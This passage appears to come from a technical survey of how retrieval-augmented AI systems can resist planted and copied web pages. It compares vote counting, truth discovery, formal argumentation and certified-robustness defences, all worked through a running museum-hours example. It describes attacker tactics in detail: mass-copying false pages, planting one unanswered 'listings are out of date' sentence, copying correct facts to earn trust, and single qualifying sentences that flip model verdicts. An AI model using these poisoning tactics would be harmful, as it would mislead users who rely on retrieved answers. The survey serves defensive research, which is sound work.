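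Later versions of Condorcet's jury theorem let voters differ in competence as long as their average reliability is above one half, and some allow limited correlation between votes. In Karge's version, voters learn from feedback how reliable they are and abstain unless they are confident enough. This helps with honest voters who know little, but an attacker has no reason to abstain.

Planted pages violate the competence assumption, because their author means them to be wrong. Copying violates independence even when everyone is honest. Suppose each original page has a 70% chance of being right about whether the museum opens on Mondays:

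| Pages | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One page | 70% |
| Three independent pages | 78.4% |
| Five independent pages | 83.7% |
| Three independent pages and two copies of one of them | 70% |

In the last row, the copied page and its two copies always form a majority, so the other two pages cannot affect the answer. Adding copies has made the system less accurate than it was with three pages, and also overconfident. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, three independent pages that agree are right about 93% of the time, but a page and two copies of it are right only 70% of the time.

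Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that a system cannot, in general, detect copies from their text alone. The same set of reports can come from one source or from several independent ones, and a system that sees only the text must give the same answer in both cases, even though the right level of confidence differs. *MultiRAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, assigns more confidence to retrieved facts when they closely match one another, as copies do.

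Bara also measured the resulting overconfidence, using language-model agents that wrote reports on synthetic documents. Bara combined the reports with a formula that treated them as independent. With one report, the formula's range of plausible values contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it contained the true value only 26% of the time. Increasing the number of separate sources while keeping the number of reports fixed removed the overconfidence.

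Grouping similar reports was a poor remedy. When Bara changed how the reports presented their evidence, the number of groups found by one grouping method changed by 1.4 on average. A fourfold change in the number of actual sources changed the group count by only 0.04.

### Do language models discount dependent sources?

A model might still handle dependent reports well if told which ones share a source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on 2,976 artificial problems. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly.

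A second report from the same source can add some information. For example, two journalists at the same press conference may mishear different things. Shao and colleagues varied the dependence between reports from 0, where reports shared a label but erred independently, to 1, where they always agreed. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports at 0 and as one at 1.

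They then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 performed. Error is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one.

| Dependence | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error | Error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
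| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Haiku gave pure repeats almost three times the correct weight. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, gave them 3.4 and 5.5 times the correct weight. Counting each source once nearly eliminated Haiku's error on repeats but increased its error when the reports added real information.

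Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, which raised their error by 0.044 at a dependence of 0. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed near the starting probability and rarely followed the instruction, but its error still fell slightly with the instruction at a dependence of 0. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so that setting may explain the difference as much as the models themselves do.

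A gentler note explained that copies add nothing but that other reports from a shared source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of these four models. This seems a safer default than telling a model to count each source once, though the gentler note helped Haiku much less on pure repeats.

These results show that strong models can do the calculation when they have the numbers, but real pages don't come with such numbers. Opus and Sol both matched the exact probability in all 998 problems when given exact dependence figures. When Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with verbal levels, Opus matched it in 319 problems and Sol in 435. Neither version required the models to detect copying.

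In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) studied ordinary text without such figures. They gave four small open-weight models evidence on disputed questions, keeping the words and their order fixed. Presenting 160 words from one source as four records instead of one made the models 10 to 33 percentage points more likely to side with that source. Merging four sources into a single record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

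Some of that effect came from the extra headings and labels that four records need. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same layout and length, the effect had the same direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. In four of the comparisons, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

They then tested something closer to a coordinated campaign, turning one three-fact brief into four texts in different genres for each of 48 pairs of invented products. Spreading these texts over four records instead of one raised support for the promoted product by 18 points in Qwen3-8B, 10 in Qwen3-4B and 27 in Phi-4-mini, but lowered it by 4 in Mistral 7B. The order of the evidence could matter more. In a parallel test of Qwen3-8B with four independent sources, separating the sources raised support by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

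Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by source before the model sees them, deleting repeats within each group and limiting each group to one contribution. This limits the influence of copies if the grouping is correct. The standard duplicate detectors they used missed every link between the campaign texts. A method that compares meaning found the links, but the texts came from rigid templates, which probably made the task easy. Grouping by meaning could also put honest pages in the same group when they agree because they are right.

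### Estimating reliability and facts together

Another approach is to work out from the sources' records which of them deserve trust. Database researchers call this *truth discovery*. It has a circular problem, because judging a source requires knowing the facts, and finding the facts requires knowing which sources are good. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, solve it by repeated estimation:

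1. Start every source with the same accuracy and every claimed value with the same probability.
2. Estimate, for each pair of sources, how likely it is that one copied the other.
3. Score each value by adding up the weights of the sources that give it, with a discount for votes that are probably copied.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies settle.

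A source with accuracy *A* has the weight log(*nA*/(1 − *A*)), where *n* is the number of possible false values. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds in Bayes' rule.

Copy detection relies on shared mistakes. A fact usually has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so two careful sources will often agree on the truth but seldom on the same error. In Dong and colleagues' example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about every researcher. Two others copied a poor source, so a simple majority is wrong about three researchers. The poor source and its copiers share three errors, which reveals the copying.

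Dong and colleagues tested the method on real data from 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. Majority voting got 71% right. Accounting only for the stores' accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting only for copying between stores raised it to 83%, and accounting for both raised it to 87%. Being copied often was no sign that a store was reliable, since voting among only the ten most copied stores got 58% right.

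A coordinated group can exploit the circularity. If its claim wins an early round, the method treats the claim as true, raises its estimate of the group's accuracy and gives the group more weight in the next round. The copies also become harder to detect, because they no longer seem to share an error. Dong and colleagues warn of this, so they start checking for copying in the first round.

The results of their formulas depend heavily on that early judgement. If two sources are each 90% accurate, with the settings from the bookstore study, one shared value multiplies the odds of copying versus independence by about 800 when the method treats the value as false, but by only 1.09 when it treats the value as true.

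An attacker could exploit this by copying correct facts from a good site and lying only about the museum. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes fails to reveal copying when sources copy from a good one, and that chains of copying make detection even harder. The attacker's pages would build up a good record and share just one lie, which the method might accept as true if enough pages repeated it.

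A developer could gain some protection by giving a high fixed accuracy to a few sources with a good track record, instead of starting all sources as equals. On a yes-or-no question, a source with 99% accuracy contributes odds of 99 to 1. If unknown pages start at 60%, each contributes 1.5 to 1, so twelve copies that the method mistakes for independent pages outweigh the trusted source. If unknown pages start at 50%, they have no effect however many there are, but this also shuts out honest new sources. The bookstore study did not test this approach.

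Truth discovery also needs sources that make claims about many of the same things. The bookstores provided thousands of listings to compare. A RAG system that has retrieved five pages about one museum has almost nothing to compare unless it keeps records of those sites from earlier questions.

### Merging when reliability is unknown

Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, argues that counting all sources equally without such records assumes, without evidence, that they are equally reliable. Two experts whose abilities are unknown are probably not equally able.

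In the argument's example, two sources rate how implausible three scenarios are, from 0 to 3. They give scenario A ratings of 3 and 0, B ratings of 1 and 1, and C ratings of 0 and 3. With equal weights, B wins with the lowest total, 2. Suppose we then learn that the first source is twice as reliable. Doubling its ratings gives totals of 6, 3 and 3, so B and C tie. Learning more has made the answer less definite, which suggests that the original confidence in B was unjustified.

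Liberatore instead merges the sources under every possible set of positive weights and accepts only what holds in all the results. In the example, all three scenarios are possible at first, and learning that the first source is much more reliable rules out A.

With the drastic distance, this method gives the same result as joining each source's claims into one statement and keeping all maximal consistent subsets of those statements. The previous objection to keeping all such subsets was that it ignores how many sources agree. Liberatore replies that it should ignore this when reliability is unknown, since a lone source may be more reliable than all the others combined.

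For the museum, the method returns "either open and free, or closed and charging", whether the competitor plants one page or a thousand. The attacker can no longer choose the answer, but can prevent a definite one with a single page. The method is a good choice if a wrong answer would be dangerous and the user can check elsewhere, but a poor one if an attacker mainly wants to make the system useless.

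The method becomes more useful when a system knows something about the sources, because it can then rule out some of the weights. If a page comes from the museum's own site, the system could consider only weights under which that page counts for more than all the others together. The museum's statement then outweighs any number of copies, and the system accepts a real change in opening hours as soon as the museum announces it. An attacker who can edit the museum's site, or make the system treat a forged page as coming from there, gets the same advantage.

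## What does formal argumentation add?

Formal argumentation adds a way to represent statements that matter mainly because they weaken other evidence, such as "the older listings are out of date". It records which pieces of evidence attack which others and uses those attacks to determine what to accept. Merging rules compare statements about the world, such as "the museum opens on Mondays", and have no special way to handle statements that weaken other evidence.

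Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, introduced the framework that most later work builds on. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It leaves out what the arguments are about, so you can draw it as dots joined by arrows. A few definitions then pick out the sets of arguments that someone could sensibly accept together:

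- A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The *grounded extension* starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. Add every argument that these defend, then every argument that the enlarged set defends, and stop when nothing new comes in.

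Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which is the cautious choice and may be empty. A framework can have several preferred extensions, each like one side's complete position in a dispute.

### The museum as an attack graph

Suppose pages A, B and C list the museum as open on Mondays and page D lists it as closed. If each page is treated as one argument, A, B and C each attack D, and D attacks each of them, because D contradicts all three.

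Every page has an attacker, so the grounded extension, which is built up from unattacked pages, is empty. A system that accepts only pages in the grounded extension would have to abstain. There are two preferred extensions, {A, B, C} and {D}. D defends itself against A, B and C by attacking each of them.

The result would be the same with 99 "open" pages, so one planted page can force abstention. It would also be the same with a thousand copies of D, so an attacker can't get a claim accepted by repeating it. Keeping all maximal consistent subsets had the same strength and weakness.

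We now add page E, which contains the sentence "Older listings that show Monday opening are out of date." E attacks A, B and C, and nothing attacks E, so the grounded extension starts with E. Since E attacks all of D's attackers, it defends D, and the extension becomes {D, E}. This is also the only preferred extension, so both definitions give the same result. The system now accepts that the museum is closed, and it would still do so if 99 pages listed the museum as open.

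A, B and C disagree with D about Mondays but contain nothing about whether old listings can be trusted, so they do not attack E. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) describes how ASPIC+, a widely used system that builds arguments from premises and rules, distinguishes *rebutting* from *undercutting*. Rebutting an argument means attacking its conclusion, and undercutting it means attacking the step from its premises to its conclusion. Arguments with contradictory conclusions normally rebut each other. An undercutting attack goes one way unless somebody supplies a reply.

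Web pages rarely include a reply to the claim that they are out of date. The owner of an honest listing has no reason to add "and this listing is still current, whatever you read elsewhere". An attacker can therefore write one sentence that attacks every honest page and goes unanswered, and can put it on the same page as the false opening hours. Planted texts that claimed a recent change also worked best against GPT-5.5 in *DenialRAG*.

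A system can protect itself by requiring support for any claim about other evidence. The graph represents this requirement as a standing objection, F: "Nothing outside page E backs its claim." F attacks E until the system finds such backing. If the system then fetches a notice of the change, G, from the museum's own web address, G attacks F.

| What the graph contains | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
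|---|---|---|
| A, B, C against D | Empty | {A, B, C} and {D} |
| The same, plus E | {D, E} | {D, E} |
| The same, plus objection F | {F} | {A, B, C, F} and {D, F} |
| The same, plus notice G | {D, E, G} | {D, E, G} |

With F in place, an unsupported E has no effect, and the original conflict remains unresolved. The system has not ruled out a change, so a true notice leads it to search for confirmation instead of giving a wrong answer. With G, the system accepts the change. F has to apply only to claims about other evidence, because if it applied to every page, the system could not accept any of them.

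### Letting reliability decide which attacks succeed

So far, every attack has succeeded regardless of its source. A system with information about its sources' reliability can cancel attacks by less reliable sources on more reliable ones. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) gives every piece of evidence a credibility score. When two pieces contradict each other, only the higher-scoring one attacks the other.

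If A, B and C each score 0.6 and D scores 0.3, the three pages attack D, and the grounded extension is {A, B, C}. If D is the museum's own page and scores 0.9, it attacks the other three, and the grounded extension is {D}. Both sets of scores resolve the standoff, and in the second case adding more copies of A would not restore it.

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the body of the same report, along with a correction in TIME, attributed the injury to a tear caused by vomiting. A model that read the passages without argumentation answered yes. The scoring model gave the body text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body text attacked the headline. The answering model answered correctly when the scores and the grounded extension were added to its prompt. A score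 for the whole source would not have helped, because the headline and the body text came from the same report.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, a page that scores 0.61 defeats one that scores 0.60 as completely as a page that scores 0.99 would, so anyone who can raise a page's score slightly may control the result. Second, Han and colleagues add no attack between pages with equal scores. If all four museum pages had scored 0.6, the grounded extension would have contained all of them, including both "open" and "closed". Keeping both attacks when scores tie seems safer, because the grounded extension would then contain none of the four pages.

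Preferences may also fail to block page E's attack. In standard ASPIC+, they affect rebutting attacks, but an undercutting attack succeeds however weak its source. This rule makes sense for someone reasoning honestly, who should stop relying on a thermometer after any hint that it is broken. But if the text is planted, the rule would let an anonymous page disqualify a newspaper's listing, so a system should apply the reliability test to undercutting attacks too.

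The framework does not supply the reliability scores. They could come from a source's record on earlier questions, as in truth discovery, or from established facts about who controls a web address. If a model estimates them from the text, an attacker can influence them by writing well.

### Degrees of strength

In Dung's framework, an argument is either accepted or not. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* instead gives arguments degrees of strength. It adds a support relation alongside attack and gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. A *gradual semantics* is a formula that computes the arguments' final strengths from the base scores, attacks and supports.

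Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a semantics called DF-QuAD. Let *v*₀ be an argument's base score. First combine the strengths of its *n* attackers:

*v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂) … (1 − *v*ₙ)

With no attackers, *v*ₐ is 0. Combine the supporters in the same way to get *v*ₛ. The final strength is then:

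- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if the supporters are stronger
- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) otherwise

For the museum, give the claim "open on Mondays" a neutral base score of 0.5 and every page a base score of 0.6:

| Pages | Supporters combined | Attackers combined | Strength of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for, one against | 0.936 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| Three for, three against | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.500 |
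| Three for, four against | 0.936 | 0.974 | 0.481 |
| Three for, one against, and E attacks the three | 0.561 | 0.600 | 0.481 |

The number of pages on each side matters again. One planted page can no longer force a tie, but four can outweigh three honest pages, as under the sum rule for merging. Page E is still powerful because it lowers each honest page from 0.6 to 0.24, which has about the same effect on the claim as adding three more copies of D.

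Base scores don't behave like probabilities, although they look like them. In DF-QuAD, six pages with a base score of 0.6 outweigh a page with 0.99, whereas Bayes' rule requires twelve. Seven pages with a base score of 0.5 also outweigh it, although Bayes' rule gives a source with 50% accuracy no weight. A developer who gives unknown pages a score of 0.5, intending it to be neutral, therefore gives them considerable weight.

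### ArgLLMs

Freedman and colleagues call their system ArgLLMs, for argumentative large language models. It checks whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. The model gives each argument a base score by estimating how valid it is, from 0 to 100%. The claim itself gets either 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
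3. A program applies DF-QuAD and labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

The table shows accuracy with one argument on each side. Half of the claims in each set were true. The sets cover common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions.

| Model and claims | Asked directly | Reasoning step by step | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at model's estimate |
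|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Formal argumentation is about as accurate as the same model without the arguments, provided that the claim starts from the model's own estimate. Without that estimate, accuracy drops by 7 to 9 points, so much of it comes from the model's prior opinion rather than from the debate.

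Freedman and colleagues care more about being able to inspect and correct the result. The arguments and their scores fully determine the verdict, whereas a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because a fallacious counterargument had a base score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true. They also prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument that favours a claim, or raising such an argument's base score, never lowers the claim's strength.

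This guarantee also helps attackers. If the base scores stay the same, planting another supporting page can never hurt an attacker's claim. By contrast, a method that detects copying can penalise a source for repeating others' mistakes.

### ArgRAG, and how it can turn into a vote

ArgLLMs weigh arguments that the model itself has written, so in this form they test its parametric knowledge. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, apply the same idea to retrieved documents:

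1. Retrieve passages for the claim.
2. Have a language model label each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and drop the irrelevant ones.
3. Label the relations between the remaining passages too.
4. Give everything a base score of 0.5.
5. Compute the claim's final strength and accept or reject it.

ArgRAG uses a different formula, called quadratic energy semantics. It adds the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers to get a total *z*. The claim's strength then moves towards 1 if *z* is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative, by the fraction *z*²/(1 + *z*²) of the remaining distance. If we ignore the relations between the pages, three museum pages for "open" and one against give *z* = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The fraction is one half, so the claim's strength moves from 0.5 to 0.75.

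Zhu and colleagues report strong accuracy on two fact-checking benchmarks, PubHealth and RAGuard (unrelated to the filter of that name). But the system's base scores are all equal, so it doesn't take into account who wrote what.

In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) simulated 480 people whose digital assistants hold five records about them: a profile, a planner, a daily self-report, an objective log and data from a device. The records conflict in realistic ways. For example, the planner overstates how much someone exercises. The assistant must answer 18 questions about each person, such as how many nights they slept at least seven hours.

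In their adaptation of ArgRAG, a record supports an answer if it gives that answer and attacks it if it gives a different one. All records have equal weight, and there are no relations between them. If *n* of *N* records give an answer, it has *n* supporters and *N* − *n* attackers, so the strongest answer is always the one that the most records give, the same result as a plurality vote.

That vote was right about 69% of the time. Using the single best record for each question did better, at 77.3%, because a biased majority often outvoted an accurate minority. The best method reached 80.3%. It learned from examples with known answers how often each record gives each value when a different one is correct. GPT-5.4 and three other language models that read the records directly reached 70.0% at most, and describing each record's bias in the prompt raised their scores by only 0.8 to 5.9 points.

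The original ArgRAG also uses relations between passages, so it is not simply a vote. But those relations seem unlikely to help against planted documents. Passages that agree support one another, so planted texts that paraphrase each other would presumably strengthen each other.

### Does it make answers more accurate?

Han and colleagues tested both kinds of framework on three sets of fact-checking questions, using DeepSeek V4 Flash to read the evidence. Their own method has a model identify which pieces of evidence contradict each other, uses credibility scores to set the direction of each attack, and computes the grounded extension. The answering model then receives all the evidence, the scores and a list of the accepted pieces. The table shows accuracy with the ten best-matching pieces of evidence.

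| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no documents | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Documents, no argumentation | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| ArgRAG with base scores from a model | 69.0% | 65.8% | 80.5% |
| Grounded extension, all questions | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Grounded extension, only if it excludes something | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

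ArgRAG was less accurate on all three sets than the same model with no documents. An ordinary prompt worked slightly better when the system added the grounded extension only in cases where the extension excluded something. But a separate model that scores the possible answers got 86.0% on DeepFact-Bench from the same evidence, better than any version with argumentation.

The gains are small partly because the grounded extension usually accepted every piece of evidence, as it did for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. On CONFACT, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.7% when the answering model received only the list of accepted pieces, barely changed when it received only the credibility scores, and rose to 80.3% when it received both.

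Results for debates were similar. Across six collections where the task was to predict outcomes such as who won a debate, ArgLLMs were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for asking the model directly. A version by Han and colleagues reached 78.4%, but it took its starting estimate from a model that scored 77.0% alone. With a neutral starting estimate, its accuracy fell to 74.8%.

These tests show little benefit for ordinary questions. Han and colleagues did not test the method on planted documents, which would make conflicts more common. The method would also leave a rejected document in the answering model's context, so the model could still follow an instruction hidden in it.

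### Can language models work out the semantics themselves?

A developer might hope to skip the program and ask a model to reason about attacks and defences in its head. Deveci and colleagues tested this with 1,440 symbolic problems in ASPIC+, covering twelve tasks, and checked the answers with a program. The 18 models came from the Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. (Claude and OpenAI's proprietary models were not among them.)

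The share of fully correct answers ranged from zero for the smallest model to 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most models gave mostly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. When asked which claims the grounded extension accepts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 89.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got only 34.2% of the problems completely right. Qwen3.5 27B solved 72.5% of the simplest third of these problems and 10.0% of the most complex third.

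A nearly correct analysis is of limited use, because a single wrong status can reverse the answer. In the museum graph, a model that overlooks objection F would accept that the museum is closed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash also solved a larger share of problems when an argument was as strong as its last uncertain step (92.9%) than when it was as strong as its weakest part (71.8%). The two groups contained different problems, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Training a small Qwen model on such problems raised its overall success rate from 20.4% to 53.3%, but it improved mainly on tasks that involve constructing an argument. Its success rate on tasks that involve analysing a given situation rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

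There is little reason to accept these errors, because a short program computes the grounded extension exactly. The model then only needs to read the documents and identify the arguments and attacks.

### One true sentence in the wrong place

Models are also easiest to mislead when they read the documents. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, added one sentence to evidence from which a model had drawn the right conclusion. The sentence was meant to be true, and it qualified the step from the evidence to the conclusion without stating a different conclusion. This makes it an undercutting attack.

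In one case, a model had correctly judged a piece of code vulnerable because it let someone inject HTML into a page. The added note correctly stated that the code writes to a memory buffer without overrunning it. This had nothing to do with the HTML flaw, but the model switched to "safe" with 98% confidence.

Hu and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 medical research questions and 1,000 pieces of code. When an attacker could try up to ten sentences and keep any that worked, correct answers changed to wrong ones 54.9% of the time in proprietary models and 80.0% in open-weight models. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing any responses, the success rate on the medical questions ranged from 26.8% to 56.7% across ten models.

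The results for code probably overstate the problem. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, and the open-weight models averaged 54.4% accuracy before the attack, so many of their "correct" answers must have been lucky guesses. The medical results are better evidence, since the proprietary models started at 71.4% and still changed 57.8% of their correct answers. Comparison sentences that qualified a side issue or neutrally restated the evidence worked 22.0 and 26.5 percentage points less often, respectively, so the effect does not come merely from adding text.

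Fact-checking does not stop this kind of sentence. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged the sentences that had fooled it, it both confirmed that the evidence supported the sentence and failed to identify it as the addition in 83% of cases in medicine and 91% in code.

Discussion among models did not help either. Hu and colleagues formed teams of three models that all read the added sentence, and chose the cases so that half of the teams were wrong before the debate. Afterwards 59.5% were wrong, because debate turned 23.7% of the right teams wrong and only 4.7% of the wrong teams right.

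An explicit graph could have prevented the mistake about the code. "The code is vulnerable because it overruns a buffer" and "the code is vulnerable because it allows HTML injection" are separate arguments. The note attacks only the buffer argument, so the HTML argument stands and the verdict doesn't change. But this works only if the attack arrow in the graph points to the right argument, and a model that misreads the note may also draw the arrow wrong.

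### Where errors enter

The final computation is exact, so errors come from its inputs, starting with how documents are divided into arguments. *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into claims that each state one fact. If the pieces are too large, one argument mixes several facts and can hide a contradiction. For instance, if a whole museum page were one argument, a mistake about the fee could discredit the page's correct opening hours. If the pieces are too small, they lose the context that shows how they relate. *ArbGraph* also merges claims that state the same thing, so that repetition doesn't look like independent support. The merged claim still lists all its sources, but the text can't show whether they are independent.

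Labelling relations is riskier, because one arrow can change the outcome. If a model overlooks E's attack on page A in the museum graph, E no longer defends D against A. The grounded extension shrinks from {D, E} to {E}, and the system no longer has an answer about Mondays. The opposite mistake, labelling winter and summer hours as a contradiction, creates a conflict between two correct pages.

*ArgRE* (2026) uses argumentation to settle conflicts between software requirements that agents have negotiated in separate sessions. A language model judges whether two requirements conflict, and only judgments above a threshold become attacks. The results can depend on this threshold. At the cautious setting, no judgments passed. Lowering the threshold added attacks, and different semantics began to give different results for the same requirements.

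Base scores are the remaining weak point. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have three small models write the arguments and a stronger one, GPT-4o mini, score them. This combination beat both the small models and GPT-4o mini working alone. They suggest that a separate scorer could mark down arguments from a model that is trying to mislead the others, but leave testing this to future work. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train the scorer instead. DF-QuAD's formula lets them trace an error in the verdict back to the scores that caused it and adjust those scores. Their system also has an "uncertain" verdict for claims of middling strength, which would suit a museum claim at 0.481.

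Neither system has been tested against an attacker who writes arguments to earn a high score. In the museum example, the claim that the museum is open ends with a score of 0.60 when page E has a base score of 0.3. If better writing raises E's base score to 0.6, the claim's score falls to 0.48, although nothing about the museum or the other pages has changed.

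## Which defences come with a proof, and what does it assume?

An attack success rate covers only the attacks somebody has tried. A better-written planted page may do more damage, as page E did in the museum graph once its base score went up. *Certified robustness* is stronger because it requires a proof that an answer keeps a stated quality however an attacker alters a limited number of documents. The proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, but only if its assumptions hold.

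### One answer per page

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first RAG defence with such a proof for free-text answers. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and the system combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it, even if it contains instructions, because the model never reads it alongside the other passages.

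The proof is easiest to follow for a plain vote. Suppose the model reads ten museum pages one at a time and answers "open" from seven and "closed" from three. Altering one page can at most turn one "open" into a "closed", which cuts the four-vote lead by two. One altered page therefore leaves "open" ahead by at least 6 to 4, but two can produce a 5 to 5 tie. In general, the winner is safe against *k* altered pages if its lead is greater than 2*k*.

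The same arithmetic lets a system work back from the votes it counts. If the count is seven to three for "open", and the system can assume that at most one page is planted, it can conclude that the original pages also favoured "open".

An attacker who adds pages instead of altering them pushes the lowest-ranked pages out of the top ten. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the pages that are sure to remain, and require a lead greater than the number of added pages. With two added pages, the result depends on what the two displaced pages said. If both said "open", the remaining count is 5 to 3 for "open" and the attacker can force a tie. If both said "closed", the count is 7 to 1 and "open" still wins.

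The proof shows only that the answer will not change, so the answer may still be wrong. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test questions on which the answer is both correct and proven not to change. Computing it requires clean passages and the right answers, so it can be measured on a test set but not for a question a user has just asked.

A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text it would count "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

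The first method extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each word once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. For short answers, the method keeps a keyword if it appears in three answers or in a fifth of them, whichever is fewer. In the museum example the threshold is two, so the method keeps both "open" and "closed", and the model has to choose between them without knowing the counts. The keyword method can therefore fail where a plain vote would be safe. To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues find every keyword that the attacker could push across the threshold, run the model on every possible combination and take the worst result.

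For each token of the answer, the second method adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token after reading each passage. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one planted passage cannot overturn a lead of more than 1 among the others. If the lead is below a set margin, the system uses the token the model would choose with no documents.

The table shows results for Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, with ten passages. In cells with two figures, the first is accuracy with no attack and the second is certified accuracy against one planted passage. A language model scored the biographies out of 100.

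| Method | News, multiple choice | News, short answers | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21% | 2% | 10% | 19.6 |
| Plain RAG | 79% | 61% | 57% | 71.8 |
| Plain vote | 78%, 69% | – | – | – |
| Keywords | – | 64%, 34% | 56%, 31% | 62.2, 46.4 |
| Probabilities | – | 61%, 31% | 53%, 36% | 70.6, 38.8 |

(The certified score of 38.8 is an estimate from a sample of the possible outputs.)

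The plain vote could certify most of its correct answers, but the free-text methods could certify only about half to two-thirds of theirs. Under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran, the keyword method got 64% of the short news questions right, compared with the certified 34%. The certified figure is a lower limit, and these results don't show how close to it a cleverer attacker could push the accuracy.

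Isolation also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. Xiang and colleagues found small losses on most questions and larger ones on biographies. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results for the keyword method. With Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 62% to 51% on Natural Questions and from 72% to 56% on short news questions. Reading passages in groups of three recovers some accuracy, but one planted passage then spoils the answer from its whole group, and ten passages make only four groups.

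### The largest set without a contradiction

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep the separate answers but use them only to decide which documents the model should read. Their system works like this:

1. Retrieve about ten documents, ranked by the search engine.
2. Have the model answer the question from each document alone, and drop the documents from which it answers "I don't know".
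3. Compare every pair of answers with a smaller model trained to detect contradictions.
4. Draw a graph in which each document is a dot and a line joins two documents whose answers contradict each other.
5. Find the largest set of dots with no line between any two of them. If several sets tie, take the one with the higher-ranked documents.
6. Give the original documents in that set to the model and ask the question again.

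In the museum example, lines join page D to pages A, B and C, so the maximum independent set, meaning the largest set of pages with no lines between them, is {A, B, C}.

If the contradiction test makes no errors and more than half of the documents are honest, the system provably selects exactly the honest ones. Honest documents do not contradict each other, so all of them can belong to one contradiction-free set. A planted document contradicts every honest one, so any contradiction-free set that includes it can contain only planted documents and must be smaller.

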